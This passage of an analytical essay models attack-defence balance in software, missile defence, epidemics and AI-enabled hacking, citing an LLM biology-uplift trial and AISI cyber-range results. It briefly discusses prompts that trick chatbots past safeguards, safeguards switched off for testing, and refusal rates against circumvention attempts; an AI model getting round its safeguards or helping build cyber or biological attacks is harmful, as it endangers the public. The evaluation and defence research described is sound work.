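- Aggregative success: the attack as a whole achieves something if it succeeds at any point, and almost nothing if it fails at all of them.

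A conflict that fails one of these conditions may still follow the pattern. The four-layer system does not meet the aggregation condition, because a flaw in one layer is useless by itself, but the attacker's chances in the table still rise and then fall.

Missile defence looks similar to the other cases at first. Suppose that a warship fires D interceptors at A incoming missiles and divides them evenly. If each interceptor has a probability P of destroying its target, and each surviving missile has a probability Q of hitting the ship, the expected number of hits is

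E[S] = Q × A × (1 − P)^(D/A)

If a ship's interceptors work 80 per cent of the time and every surviving missile hits, then 10 missiles against 10 interceptors lead to 2 hits, and 100 against 100 lead to 20. The share that gets through stays at 20 per cent, but the ship suffers ten times as many hits.

To keep the expected number of hits at 0.4, the ship needs 20 interceptors against 10 missiles, 150 against 50 and 1,000 against 250. The number of interceptors needed per missile rises from two to three to four, which increasingly favours the attacker.

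Growth on both sides would stop helping the attacker if the ship could fill the air with interceptors so densely that no missile could get past. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that it could, because the interceptors would get in one another's way and destroy one another. A ship can also store and launch only a limited number. Missile defence therefore probably does not meet the condition of defensive saturation, and they expect growth on both sides to keep helping the attacker.

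Garfinkel and Dafoe are more hopeful about using drones to defend against drone swarms, which are large groups of drones that coordinate their movements. An interceptor missile gets one chance to hit its target, whereas a defensive drone might hover near the ship, avoid other drones and take on several attackers in turn. A large enough defensive swarm might then close every approach. In 2019 they called attacks by armed swarms speculative, and thought it plausible but far from certain that such attacks would follow the pattern. The use of small drones in Ukraine does not settle the question, because a human pilot usually steers each one separately. Defenders might also rely mainly on guns or other weapons that hit many drones at once, so the number of defensive drones would matter less.

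### When one side grows faster

Both models assume that the two sides' investments grow together. In the software example, if both sides go from finding 10 of the 100 flaws to finding 90, the attacker has 9 useful flaws before and after. If only the attacker improves, the number of useful flaws rises from 9 to 81. If only the defender improves, the attacker is left with 1.

A defender that has covered every flaw no longer needs to match the attacker's spending. If a system has 100 flaws and the attacker finds them all, it can still use only the ones the defender has missed, however much more it spends. A country with less money than its rival could therefore still be secure if it can afford full coverage, while a country that falls slightly short may gain little from outspending its rival.

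Murphy and Stone argue that many organisations are far from full coverage and are not trying to reach it. They cite British government figures showing that only 32 per cent of businesses have a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, and only 40 per cent have adopted two-factor authentication, a second check besides a password. These firms spend little because few attackers have targeted them, and they tend to spend more only after an attack succeeds. When a developer finds a flaw and publishes a fix, it makes little difference to firms that don't install it. Large technology companies could then reach the second half of Garfinkel and Dafoe's pattern while smaller firms remain in the first half.

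### When the attack surface grows too

A larger budget often buys more software, more devices and more connections, all of which need protection. If both sides in the illustration search ten times as hard but the system now has 1,000 flaws instead of 100, each side still finds half of them. The number of flaws that only the attacker finds then grows from 25 to 250. If the number of flaws keeps growing in proportion to effort, growth always favours the attacker. The invasion model behaves the same way if the front lengthens as fast as the armies grow.

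In *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, Majumdar and Chavan (2026) examine this problem for attacks on AI systems, such as prompts that trick a chatbot into ignoring its safeguards. They assume that in each round of testing the defender has at least a probability ε of finding any given unfixed attack, that fixes work, and that later updates do not undo them. If the number of possible attacks is fixed at N, the chance that any remain unfixed after t rounds is at most N(1 − ε)^t.

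If ε is 10 per cent, 88 rounds are enough to be 99 per cent sure of covering 100 attacks, and 175 rounds are enough for a million. The number of rounds grows this slowly only because ε is assumed to stay the same as the number of attacks grows. To have a 10 per cent chance of finding each of a million attacks, testers would have to find about 100,000 in the first round. A team that can find only ten per round would need at least 100,000 rounds. If the number of possible attacks grows without limit, for example because users can have longer and longer conversations with the system, each attack may eventually get a fix even though at least one is always open.

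Defenders can offset part of this growth if protecting one place helps them protect others. Bono (2026), in *The Adversarial Discount*, models an organisation with N attack surfaces, such as email, laptops and cloud accounts. He compares how much one more unit of attack raises the risk of a breach with how much one more unit of defence lowers it. If the defender has to divide a fixed capacity for analysing warning signs among all N surfaces, this ratio is initially

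R = bN ÷ (1 + γ(N − 1))

where b is the ratio for a single surface. The quantity γ runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much a warning sign on one surface helps to detect attacks on the others.

If b is 0.5, defence has the advantage on a single surface. With 100 surfaces, R is 50 if signals are not shared and stays at 0.5 if they are fully shared. Even if γ is only 0.1, R is 4.6 and can never exceed 5, however many surfaces there are. But Bono does not measure γ and treats all surfaces as alike. R also compares only the next unit of effort on each side, so it can stay at 0.5 under full sharing even though more surfaces still mean more breaches.

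New flaws also keep appearing while defenders are still fixing old ones. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026) models this as a queue. Developers create flaws at a steady rate, and defenders take time to find each one and then fix them in turn. Meanwhile, each flaw attracts attackers, who attract more attackers. The average number of exploits per flaw stays finite only if the number of attackers grows more slowly than defenders find flaws and more slowly than they clear the queue.

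In one example, the number of attackers per flaw grows at a rate of 0.15, while defenders find flaws at a rate of 0.25 and clear the queue at 0.20. Attackers exploit each flaw 34 times on average. If both sides double their capabilities, the queue clears much faster, at 1.20, but the number of attackers grows at 0.55, faster than the 0.50 rate at which defenders find flaws. The average number of exploits per flaw becomes infinite, because a few flaws stay undiscovered for so long that they attract enormous numbers of attackers.

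If both sides improve by only a fifth, the formula gives an average of about 18 exploits, because the defender can clear its backlog. If they improve by three-fifths, it gives about 80. Equal growth here helps the defender first and the attacker later, which is the reverse of the order Garfinkel and Dafoe describe.

This reversal depends on what the extra investment speeds up. Cosandal and colleagues keep constant the rate at which each attacker exploits a flaw and moves on. If that rate doubles along with the others, the average falls from 34 to about 7. The average also becomes infinite only if the supply of attackers is unlimited, and it stays finite in another version of their model, where attackers gradually lose interest in a flaw.

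## How delay decides the outcome, with epidemics as the worked case

In the queueing model, a defender with plenty of capacity could still suffer heavy losses because a few flaws stayed undiscovered for too long. The same can happen in any contest where the defender has to build its defence after the threat appears. Warning time runs from the defender's first usable sign of the threat to the harm. Response time is how long the defender needs to recognise the threat, develop a countermeasure and put it in place. Such a defence works only if

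warning time ≥ response time

A town with twelve hours' warning of a flood stays dry if it can raise a barrier in ten hours, but not if it needs fourteen, however good the barrier would have been. The two hours between the flood's arrival and the barrier's completion are an exposure gap, when the threat can do harm and the countermeasure is not ready. The same comparison of warning time with response time applies to a company that has to fix its software before attackers use a flaw, and to a state whose enemy takes weeks to arrive.

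Epidemics are a good worked case because researchers can measure how fast the harm grows and public records show how long each part of the response took.

### Where the time goes

A response consists of recognition, development, production and deployment. If these stages take 20, 60, 30 and 40 days, and each has to wait for the one before, the response takes 150 days. Halving development would save 30 days. So would making the doses while trials are still running, though the manufacturer may have to throw them away if the trials fail. But even a vaccine that took no time to develop would arrive only after 90 days.

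In 2026 an outbreak of Ebola in the Democratic Republic of the Congo tested all four parts. The cause was Bundibugyo, a rare species of the virus that had no approved vaccine or treatment. The World Health Organization (WHO) declared an international emergency on 17 May.

Recognition of the outbreak was slow, though estimates of the delay differ. A WHO official quoted by Kresge, Kinzelmann and Kew in *Ebola outbreak likely started months ago, spread undetected in Africa* said that the virus had circulated for "a couple of months" before laboratories identified it on 15 May. Insurance Journal (2026) gives officials' estimate of the delay as four weeks. *100 Days into the Bundibugyo response* (2026), a briefing from CEPI, a coalition that funds vaccine development, gives the time from the first case to the first report to WHO as less than two weeks. That is probably too short, since it would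 put the first case at about the same time as the first confirmed death, on 20 April.

Many Ebola symptoms resemble those of malaria. The first tests health workers used came back negative because they could detect only the more common Zaire species. The International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat's *A hundred days into an Ebola outbreak, the world moved fast* argues that a test for several species would have caught the virus in the first sample. Such a test would not have shortened the weeks-long delay before anyone took a sample.

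*100 days into the Bundibugyo emergency, unprecedented speed is still not enough* (Lurie and Kelland, 2026) reports that the first volunteers received an experimental vaccine 80 days after the first case report. The same step took more than twice as long in the West African epidemic of 2014–16, and regulators did not approve the first Ebola vaccine, Ervebo, until 2019, according to WXXI News' *What will it take to get a vaccine for the Ebola strain* (2026).

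These early trials test whether a vaccine is safe and produces an immune response. To learn whether it prevents disease, researchers have to give it to people at risk of infection. CEPI's *First vaccine designed for Bundibugyo ebolavirus begins efficacy testing in DRC* (2026) reports that the first vaccine specifically against Bundibugyo entered such a trial on 30 November. That was 197 days after the emergency declaration.

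Production was the fastest part. The Serum Institute of India took only 14 days to make enough vaccine for the first trials because it already had a production line for vaccines of the same type. By the end of November it had made about 620,000 doses.

Deploying a vaccine depends less on science than developing one does. A vaccine does little for people whom health workers cannot reach or who do not trust them. Health Policy Watch's *Ebola at 100 Days* reports that 60 per cent of recent deaths occurred outside treatment centres, and that attacks during the first 100 days injured 12 Red Cross volunteers.

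Governments and companies can do much of this work before an outbreak. They can stock tests that cover whole families of viruses, keep production lines running, write trial protocols and train local staff. Some of the gaps in 2026 would have cost little to close. CEPI reports that laboratories already had the test methods and blood samples from survivors, but lost time arranging agreements to move samples across borders.

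A trial of whether a vaccine prevents disease is much harder to run before an outbreak, because it has to take place where people are catching the disease. Moderna designed its COVID-19 vaccine in 36 hours, but the first approval came eleven months later. When a vaccine only needs an update, regulators can sometimes rely on data from the earlier version, and Moderna's omicron update took nine weeks to win approval.

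### The arithmetic of an epidemic

A flood barrier that is two hours late may be useless, but a late vaccine can still protect everyone whom the disease has not yet reached. The harm from delay therefore depends on how quickly the disease spreads. Suppose that health officials detect an outbreak at 100 cases and that a vaccine is ready 100 days later. If nothing slows the spread and cases double every T days, the number when the vaccine arrives is

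100 × 2^(100/T)

| Cases double every | Cases when the vaccine arrives | The same, if detection is 30 days earlier | Days from 100 cases to 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 days | 105 million | 1.6 million | 66 |
| 10 days | 102,000 | 12,800 | 133 |
| 20 days | 3,200 | 1,100 | 266 |

In 100 days, a disease with a five-day doubling time doubles 20 times, which multiplies the initial 100 cases by about a million. With a ten-day doubling time, it doubles only 10 times, which multiplies them by about a thousand. If the government aims to stay below a million cases, the last column shows its warning time. A 100-day response comes 34 days too late for the fastest disease in the table and 33 days early for the next fastest.

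Detecting the outbreak 30 days earlier, with a vaccine still following 100 days after detection, removes six doublings at the fastest rate and so divides the total by 64. Cutting the response from 100 days to 70 would have the same effect. Early detection is limited, however, because 30 days before the outbreak reached 100 cases there were only one or two, so a clinic would have had to recognise almost the first patient. Delay after the vaccine is ready increases the total at the same rate, so if it takes another 20 days to vaccinate enough people, 105 million cases become 1.7 billion.

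The exponential model cannot hold for long. Another 50 days of doubling every five days would produce 107 billion cases, about 13 times the number of people alive. Growth slows as the disease runs out of people to infect, and it usually slows well before then because people avoid contact and health workers isolate patients. The model is also unreliable at the start, when an outbreak may die out by chance or dozens of people may catch the disease at one crowded funeral.

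The Congo outbreak stopped growing exponentially early on. Confirmed cases in the Congo rose from 515 on 6 June (WHO, *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus, Democratic Republic of the Congo & Uganda*, 2026) to 4,665 on 12 August (WHO, *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus*, 2026), doubling about every 21 days. A later WHO bulletin with the same title gives 8,728 cases by 6 October, a doubling time of 61 days. Weekly cases were then almost flat, at 475 to 487. By 30 November the total was about 12,100, with nearly 6,000 deaths. If it had kept doubling every 21 days after 12 August, it would have been about 170,000.

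Some of the early growth in reported cases came from increased testing, as laboratories went from 30 to 3,000 tests a day within eight weeks. The slowdown came before anyone outside the early safety trials had received a vaccine against this species, so vaccination did not cause it. At the growth rate of June to August, detecting the virus four weeks sooner would have cut later totals by about three-fifths.

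### The 100 Days Mission

The best-known attempt to shorten response time is the 100 Days Mission, which G7 leaders welcomed in June 2021. According to the G7 Chief Scientific Advisers' *100 Days Mission First Implementation Report* (2021), it aims to make tests, treatments and vaccines available within the first 100 days of a pandemic threat.

The target period starts when WHO declares an emergency, so it excludes the time taken to recognise the outbreak. In the Congo, the virus had already been spreading for between a few weeks and a couple of months by then. A response could therefore meet the target and still arrive 150 days after the first infection.

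In January 2026, before the outbreak, IPPS's *100 Days Mission Implementation Report* (2026) judged the target "not yet achievable in many areas". Several rich countries had cut their funding, and the United States had closed programmes that developed new vaccines and antiviral drugs. IPPS's *100 Days Mission Scorecard 3.0* adds that most candidate products are stuck at the first phase of human trials. IPPS is due to close in March 2027.

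On day 100 of the Ebola emergency, two vaccines were in early trials, but there was no approved vaccine or treatment, and no test that health workers could use outside a hospital or laboratory. Lurie and Kelland, who work for CEPI, concede that the gains in speed had "not been enough to change the course" of the epidemic. CEPI's *Bundibugyo and the 100 Days Mission* (2026) quotes the coalition's deputy head, who called the outbreak a stress test of the mission, not a failure. CEPI was appealing for 128 million dollars at the time, and an account of impressive but insufficient progress would help that appeal. The dates are more reliable than CEPI's interpretation, and they show that the mission missed its target by a wide margin.

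The outbreak was an easy test of vaccine development, because scientists had studied related viruses for more than a decade. A vaccine against a virus from a neglected family would probably take longer. But deployment was hard, because the virus was spreading in a war zone with poor roads and few clinics. A rich country at peace could distribute a vaccine faster.

Ervebo entered the trial testing whether vaccines prevent Bundibugyo disease in October, more than a month before the first vaccine designed for Bundibugyo, because it was already available. Researchers do not know how well Ervebo protects against this species. In the next outbreak, governments may face a similar choice between a poorly matched product now and a better one later.

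### Defences that do not depend on the agent

Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, doubts that vaccines could ever arrive soon enough to stop a biological attack. He told 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, that the omicron variant of COVID-19 infected half of Europe within 100 days of its first sequencing. An attacker who released a virus in many places at once would start the epidemic with more people infected and leave even less warning.

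*Delay, Detect, Defend* (Esvelt, 2022) proposes a three-part alternative. To delay an attack, governments would restrict the knowledge and materials it needs. They could ban experiments that identify viruses able to cause pandemics, make laboratories insure against catastrophe, and require companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their orders.

Detection would rely on sequencing all the genetic material in each sample and looking for anything whose share is growing exponentially. Laboratories would not have to choose a virus to test for in advance, so this method might have avoided the mistake with the Zaire tests. It would still need regular samples from the area where the virus was spreading.

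The defences in the third part work without any knowledge of the virus. A good respirator, a close-fitting mask with a filter, blocks particles whatever they contain. Air filters do the same for a whole room, and ultraviolet light of the right wavelength kills germs in the air. Esvelt wanted every essential worker to have reliable protective equipment, so that supplies of food, water and power would continue even in a very deadly pandemic.

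These defences need no development time, and even if they are far from perfect, they can slow the spread enough to gain the time a vaccine needs. Suppose each infected person infects two others, five days later on average, so that cases double every five days. If filters and masks prevent just under 30 per cent of those infections, each person infects 1.41 others and cases take ten days to double. In the earlier example, there would then be 102,000 cases when the vaccine arrives, instead of 105 million. Preventing half of the infections would stop the growth.

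Esvelt wrote that overhead lamps could reduce germs in the air and on surfaces by more than 90 per cent within seconds, and that the light appears to be harmless to people. The reduction in infections could be smaller, because people also infect one another at close range and in homes without lamps. Filters and lamps would have done little in the Congo, because Ebola spreads mainly through contact with the body fluids of the sick or dead. Gloves and gowns work against that route, so a defence that isn't specific to one virus can still depend on how the virus spreads.

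Respirators and lamps also take time to produce and deploy, so a country that waited for an outbreak before ordering them would face much the same delays as with a vaccine. The benefit comes from having them in place beforehand, which means paying for them in years without a pandemic, although cleaner air would also reduce ordinary colds and influenza.

### Whether biology favours offence

In Asterisk's interview *How to Prevent the Next Pandemic*, Esvelt predicted that many people would eventually be able to cause pandemics and that everyone else could do little to defend against them. A virus copies itself and its victims spread it, so an attacker only has to cause the first few infections, while the defender has to protect millions or billions of people.

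The claim depends on the attacker's goal. A pandemic virus is a poor weapon for a state that wants territory or concessions, because it spreads slowly, cannot be aimed and would also infect the state's own people. Esvelt calls such viruses strategically useless to states, though the Soviet Union's secret biological programme shows that a government may pursue them anyway. He worries more about small groups that want mass death for its own sake. Threats of retaliation do not deter them, so the defender has to rely on prevention and protection.

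Even then, Esvelt thinks defence could still succeed. He wrote in 2022 that nobody yet knew of a virus that would credibly cause a new pandemic, which is why he stressed keeping such knowledge scarce. He also thought the technology to protect whole nations was within reach, for a small fraction of what they spend on their armed forces.

The researcher Carl Shulman considered a more demanding defence, in which people live and work behind barriers like those of the highest-security laboratories. He guessed that some rich countries could manage this with today's technology if they had years of warning, but that it would take most of their economic output, as in the Second World War. His estimate is much higher than Esvelt's because it covers near-total isolation, including food production, whereas Esvelt wanted to cut transmission far enough for an outbreak to die out. The balance in biology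 could favour a prepared defender if Esvelt's cheaper measures work as well as he hopes. Otherwise, only a country with enormous resources and years of warning could protect itself.

Another reply is that making a biological weapon is harder than reading about it. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and a trained virologist in the early 1990s, yet its biological attacks killed nobody. Esvelt instead takes the case as evidence that some people have both the training and the will to commit mass murder. He also argues that published instructions have steadily reduced the need for hands-on experience. If he is right, AI systems that answer a beginner's questions could reduce it further.

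### A trial with novices in the laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and gave them eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together imitate the work of producing a virus. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, and 76 to use the internet alone. Nobody taught either group the techniques.

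The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 participants with LLMs (5.2 per cent) did so, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6 per cent). Chance could easily produce a difference of one person.

The LLM group did somewhat better on other measures. In that group, 68.8 per cent of participants succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55.3 per cent of the internet group, though this difference could also be due to chance. Participants with LLMs also tended to get further through each task. When Hong and colleagues pooled the results in an analysis they had not planned in advance, they estimated that LLMs made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean that LLMs made success less likely, to 2.62.

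The trial was too small to rule out a moderate benefit. Hong and colleagues had expected about 19 per cent of the internet group and 40 per cent of the LLM group to complete the central tasks. So few did that the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The result is better evidence against a very large benefit, at least for beginners using those models.

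The participants' accounts suggest why the benefit was small. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single LLM, perhaps because a video shows how to handle equipment better than text does. In one task the models often gave wrong answers, which beginners could not easily spot. Experts might have got more out of the same models, but the trial did not test them.

It is also unclear whether the setting made the work easier or harder than it would be for a real attacker. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to obtain materials in secret or combine the tasks into one project. But they could work only four hours a day and stopped after eight weeks, whereas a determined group could continue for years.

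The trial ran from June to August 2025, when participants could use models including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and, for about the last two weeks, GPT-5. Developers have since released much more capable systems, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case. They cite newer models built for biology, which make fewer errors in the kind of analysis where the general models failed, and tools that automate laboratory work. A beginner today might get considerably more help than the participants did.

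Hong and colleagues switched off the filters that normally block dangerous requests, so the trial measured what the models could do without them. Several AI companies added such safeguards to new models in 2025, after their own tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report*, 2026).

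AI may also help defenders design vaccines faster, but this saves little time if design already takes only days. Larger reductions in delay would have to come from earlier detection, quicker trials or better delivery, which depend on clinics, regulators and public trust as well as on software.

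## How AI is changing attack and defence in software

Researchers have measured AI's effect on attack and defence more often in software than in any other field. An AI model can attack a simulated network overnight without harming anyone, whereas a laboratory trial with novices takes weeks.

Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, collected nine arguments that defenders have the advantage in cyber conflict and nine that attackers do. In brief, and in his order (items in the same row are not pairs):

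| Said to favour defenders | Said to favour attackers |
|---|---|
| They decide how their systems are built | They need only one success |
| They can prepare to recover from an attack | They choose whom to strike |
| They can watch their own networks | They choose when to strike |
| They can add resources on the spot | They choose their goals |
| Attackers must get through every defence | Targets are easy to find |
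| Defenders outnumber attackers | Defences have to work reliably |
| An attack takes time | Defenders face more bureaucracy |
| An attack may escalate the conflict | The same weaknesses recur in many systems |
| Attackers lack legitimacy | A failure in one system can spread to others |

Lohn then asked how progress in AI would change each argument. He found the field "too multifaceted for a single answer", because AI will help attackers in some ways and defenders in others, and he calls his assessments preliminary. Scholars tend to think attackers already have the advantage, but they have reached no consensus. A cost ratio cannot settle the question either, because Lohn and colleagues found in earlier work that estimates of the cost of an offensive operation differed by a factor of a million.

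### One success against every defence

Whether attackers need only one success or must get through every defence depends on how many separate flaws an attack requires, as the earlier example of 100 flaws in four layers showed. Detection makes a long attack harder still, because the intruder has to go unnoticed at every step. If an attack takes 32 steps and the defender has an independent 10 per cent chance of spotting each, only about 3 per cent of such attacks will reach the end unseen.

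How reassuring this is depends on what the attacker wants. A spy who needs one ministry's files has a 3 per cent chance of getting them without being detected. A criminal gang that will take money from anyone can try 1,000 companies and expect to succeed at 34. The number of skilled people a gang could employ used to limit how many attacks it could attempt, but AI removes much of that limit. Automated attacks therefore help indiscriminate criminals more than spies, unless the AI also gets better at avoiding detection.

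### Owning the system

The best argument that AI favours defenders is probably that they control the system under attack. A developer can use AI to search its source code for flaws before releasing a program, as New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre recommends in *A new frontier in artificial intelligence*. Attackers cannot use flaws that the developer removes before release. In TechRadar's *How AI is reshaping the economics of cyberattacks and defense*, an executive of the security company DreamGroup writes that defenders already have the knowledge of their systems that attackers must discover.

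Many organisations have not checked which of their systems are on the internet or who is responsible for each, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) still has to advise them to do so. Most also run software that other companies wrote, and often cannot read its source code or fix it themselves. But they can disconnect a system that does not need to be online, which protects it from flaws that nobody has found yet.

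### From a flaw to an installed fix

A flaw in released software usually goes through four stages. Someone discovers it and tells the developer, usually in private, which is called disclosure. The developer then writes, tests and publishes a fix, called a patch, and each user has to install it. If an attacker discovers the flaw, they don't disclose it, and it stays open until a defender also finds it or notices an attack.

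Publishing a patch protects those who install it, but it also shows attackers where the flaw was, which endangers everyone else. In 2017 the WannaCry program spread through a flaw in Windows that Microsoft had patched two months earlier. MalwareTech's *Machine Speed is a lie* (2026) estimates that it reached between 3 and 16 million computers, though it locked the files on a few hundred thousand at most before someone activated its off switch. WannaCry spread by itself without AI, so fast automated attacks are not new. The slow part of such an attack was the expert work of finding a flaw and building a program to exploit it.

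Language models can help find software flaws, judge whether an attacker could use them and write the code to do so, according to a commentary published by RUSI, a British defence think tank. The Record's *Britain plans to build autonomous AI 'Cyber Shield' to defend nation* reports the NCSC's view that attackers can already use AI to cut the search for flaws from weeks to minutes.

AI can also help defenders search for flaws faster and can draft a patch, though the developer still has to check that the patch breaks nothing. AI helps least with installation. A hospital may have to test a patch on old equipment, wait for a night when it can restart its computers, and persuade a supplier to install the patch too.

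Suppose attackers need 20 days after a patch is released to build a working attack, and an organisation takes 30 days to install the patch. The organisation is then exposed for 10 days. If AI cuts the attackers' time to 2 days, the exposure grows to 28 days. Writing the patch faster would not shorten this period, which begins only after the patch is released. To get back to 10 days of exposure, the organisation would have to install the patch within 12 days. According to Murphy and Stone's figures, most British businesses have no policy of installing patches even within 14 days.

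### Why defenders use AI more cautiously

Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, thinks the difficulty goes beyond slow organisations. In September 2026 he wrote a post about agentic AI, which can carry out a series of actions by itself, called "One does not simply defend agentically". Martin reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026) that Chismon began with the security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that attackers' problems are technical and defenders' problems are political.

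An attacker's AI gets clear feedback because an attack either works or doesn't, and a failed attempt has little consequence for the attacker. A defender's AI often lacks such feedback. If nothing happens after it changes a setting, the change may have stopped an attack, or there may have been no attack to stop.

The defender's AI also acts on systems that people are using. A bad patch or a wrong firewall rule can cause the outage it was meant to prevent, so a human has to approve each action and answer for it. A company's board may not care much whether an attacker or a defender caused an outage, but it can hold only the defender to account.

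This argument applies most strongly to changes on live systems. Searching code for flaws before release gives a clear result and disrupts nobody. ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense* reports that Chismon considers such testing a lower-risk way to use attackers' methods for defence. The asymmetry he describes therefore mainly affects installing fixes and responding to intruders, where defenders were already slow.

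Some of the delay comes from rules that organisations could change. Chismon's post offers a framework for judging the risk of automating an action, based on the action's reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility. Summarising reports of new threats is a sensible task to automate first, because an AI can make a mistake in a summary without breaking anything.

Global Security Mag's *"AI set to help cyber attackers more than defenders", UK official warns* collects replies, mostly from people who work for security vendors. One respondent, Jacob Krell, points out that attackers cannot let an AI run freely either, because it might expose them to arrest. He suggests that organisations approve classes of reversible actions in advance. That would reduce the delay, but Chismon thinks researchers still have to work out how to prove an action is low-risk.

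### Tests on simulated networks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, has tested the cyber abilities of AI models since 2023. Its tests include about 95 short tasks at four levels of difficulty. No model could do the expert-level tasks before April 2025. A year later, AISI found that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on 73 per cent of them.

AISI also builds ranges, which are simulated networks where a model has to carry out a whole attack by itself. The results for 2026 combine those in *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, a news report from May, with the run counts in Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*:

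| Range | What it simulates | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | A small, weakly defended company network; 32 steps | Mythos Preview 3 of 10, a later version 6 of 10; GPT-5.5 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | An industrial control system | Later version of Mythos Preview 3 of 10; GPT-5.5 none |
| Zero Energy | A hardened company network | GPT-6.2 Astra 12 of 12; GPT-6 Astra 11 of 11 completed; GPT-5.6 Sol none |

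In The Last Ones, AISI planted a route for the attacker to find, which it estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours to follow. Zero Energy has no planted route and, according to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), is meant to test whether a model can find a way into a network that security specialists have designed and reviewed. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI spent five months building Zero Energy and predicted that no model released in 2026 would succeed. The median successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost 168 dollars.

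Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists several ways the test was easier than a real attack. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and no security team was watching the network or responding to the models. One standard Windows protection was off because it did not work well in the simulation. A setup mistake also let the models reach internal systems without having to break in first. Because of this mistake, the result is much better evidence of what a model can do inside a network than of whether it can get in.

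The network was also small, with no real users or outdated equipment. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. But he thought it possible, perhaps likely, that the newest models could break into some British companies unaided. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* notes that many real networks may be less secure than the simulated one. Repeated runs on a single network cannot show how many real networks are less secure.

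The jump from no successes to all of them may also exaggerate how much the models improved. If an attack takes 32 steps and a model has a 95 per cent chance of completing each one, the model finishes the attack 19 per cent of the time. At 99 per cent per step it finishes 72 per cent of the time, and at 99.9 per cent it nearly always does. Irregular, a company that evaluates models commercially, reports a more gradual change in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. GPT-6 Astra solved 39 per cent of Irregular's "hard" challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 17 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, and neither model solved any in the top difficulty category.

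Another measure of progress is how long a human expert would need for the tasks a model can complete. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* estimated that this time was doubling roughly every eight months. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reported that the doubling time had become shorter by May 2026.

These task lengths partly depend on how many tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) the tester allows. In the May tests, each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, and results were still improving at that limit. Task length also does not measure how easily a defender would notice the attack.

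### The head start

If attackers and defenders both gain from more capable models, it matters who gets them first. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), Pilz, Heim and Brown begin with the falling cost of training a model to a given level of performance. Training a program to recognise images with 93 per cent accuracy on a standard test cost over 1,000 dollars in 2017 and 5 dollars by 2021.

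Falling costs let smaller developers reach a level that only the largest could afford before. They also let the largest developers go further with the same budget. The largest investors in computing power therefore tend to reach each new capability first and to have it to themselves for a while. If the cost halves every h months and the leader spends R times as much as a follower, the follower reaches the same level after

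delay = h × log₂(R)

With h at nine months, a developer that keeps spending a tenth of the leader's budget is 30 months behind. This assumes that both benefit equally from better chips and methods. Pilz and colleagues suggest that leaders use the delay to build defences, for example by finding and fixing software flaws before weaker models can exploit them.

They also name conditions under which this fails. In some fields, possibly including biotechnology, even a much better model may not provide a defence. There may also be no room for a stronger model to do better. For example, if a weak model can already find a password that a company forgot to change, a stronger one gives defenders no lead. And a developer can end the delay by publishing a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, because anyone can then run the model without paying to train it.

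Anthropic tried to create such a head start in April 2026 with Project Glasswing, which gave Mythos Preview to a handful of large software companies before any general release. According to TechRadar's *Mythos and friends could be a 'net positive' for UK cyber security*, some people dismissed this as a publicity stunt. But Mozilla said the model had helped it find 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser, while an earlier Anthropic model had helped it find 22 in version 148.

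These are Mozilla's own figures, for two different versions of the browser, and they do not measure how many of the flaws an attacker could have used. Firefox is also unusually favourable to defenders, because Mozilla had early access to the model and the browser normally updates itself. Owning the source code gave Mozilla little advantage, since anyone can read it. A company that makes factory equipment could find just as many flaws and then wait years for its customers to install the fixes.

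Anthropic's lead over OpenAI, its main rival, was short. AISI dates the jumps in capability from Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to the same month. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports AISI's view that the recent gains were not limited to one family of models. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were both closed, however, so people could use them only through their developers, who could refuse requests and ban users.

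Such controls are incomplete. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* claims that, in the company's own tests, Astra refuses 91.5 per cent of requests that try to get round its cyber safeguards, up from 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. If repeated attempts were independent, someone who tried ten times would have a 59 per cent chance of succeeding at least once, though OpenAI might notice and block the account first.

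### How soon open models catch up

Developers lose these controls when they publish a model's weights. Users can remove the safeguards and run the model on private computers without monitoring. According to a 2025 Computer Weekly report, a former NCSC head argued that attack and defence had been roughly balanced partly because the most dangerous tools stayed with the most capable actors, who tended to be rational and wary of escalation. Capable open-weight models could give many more people similar tools.

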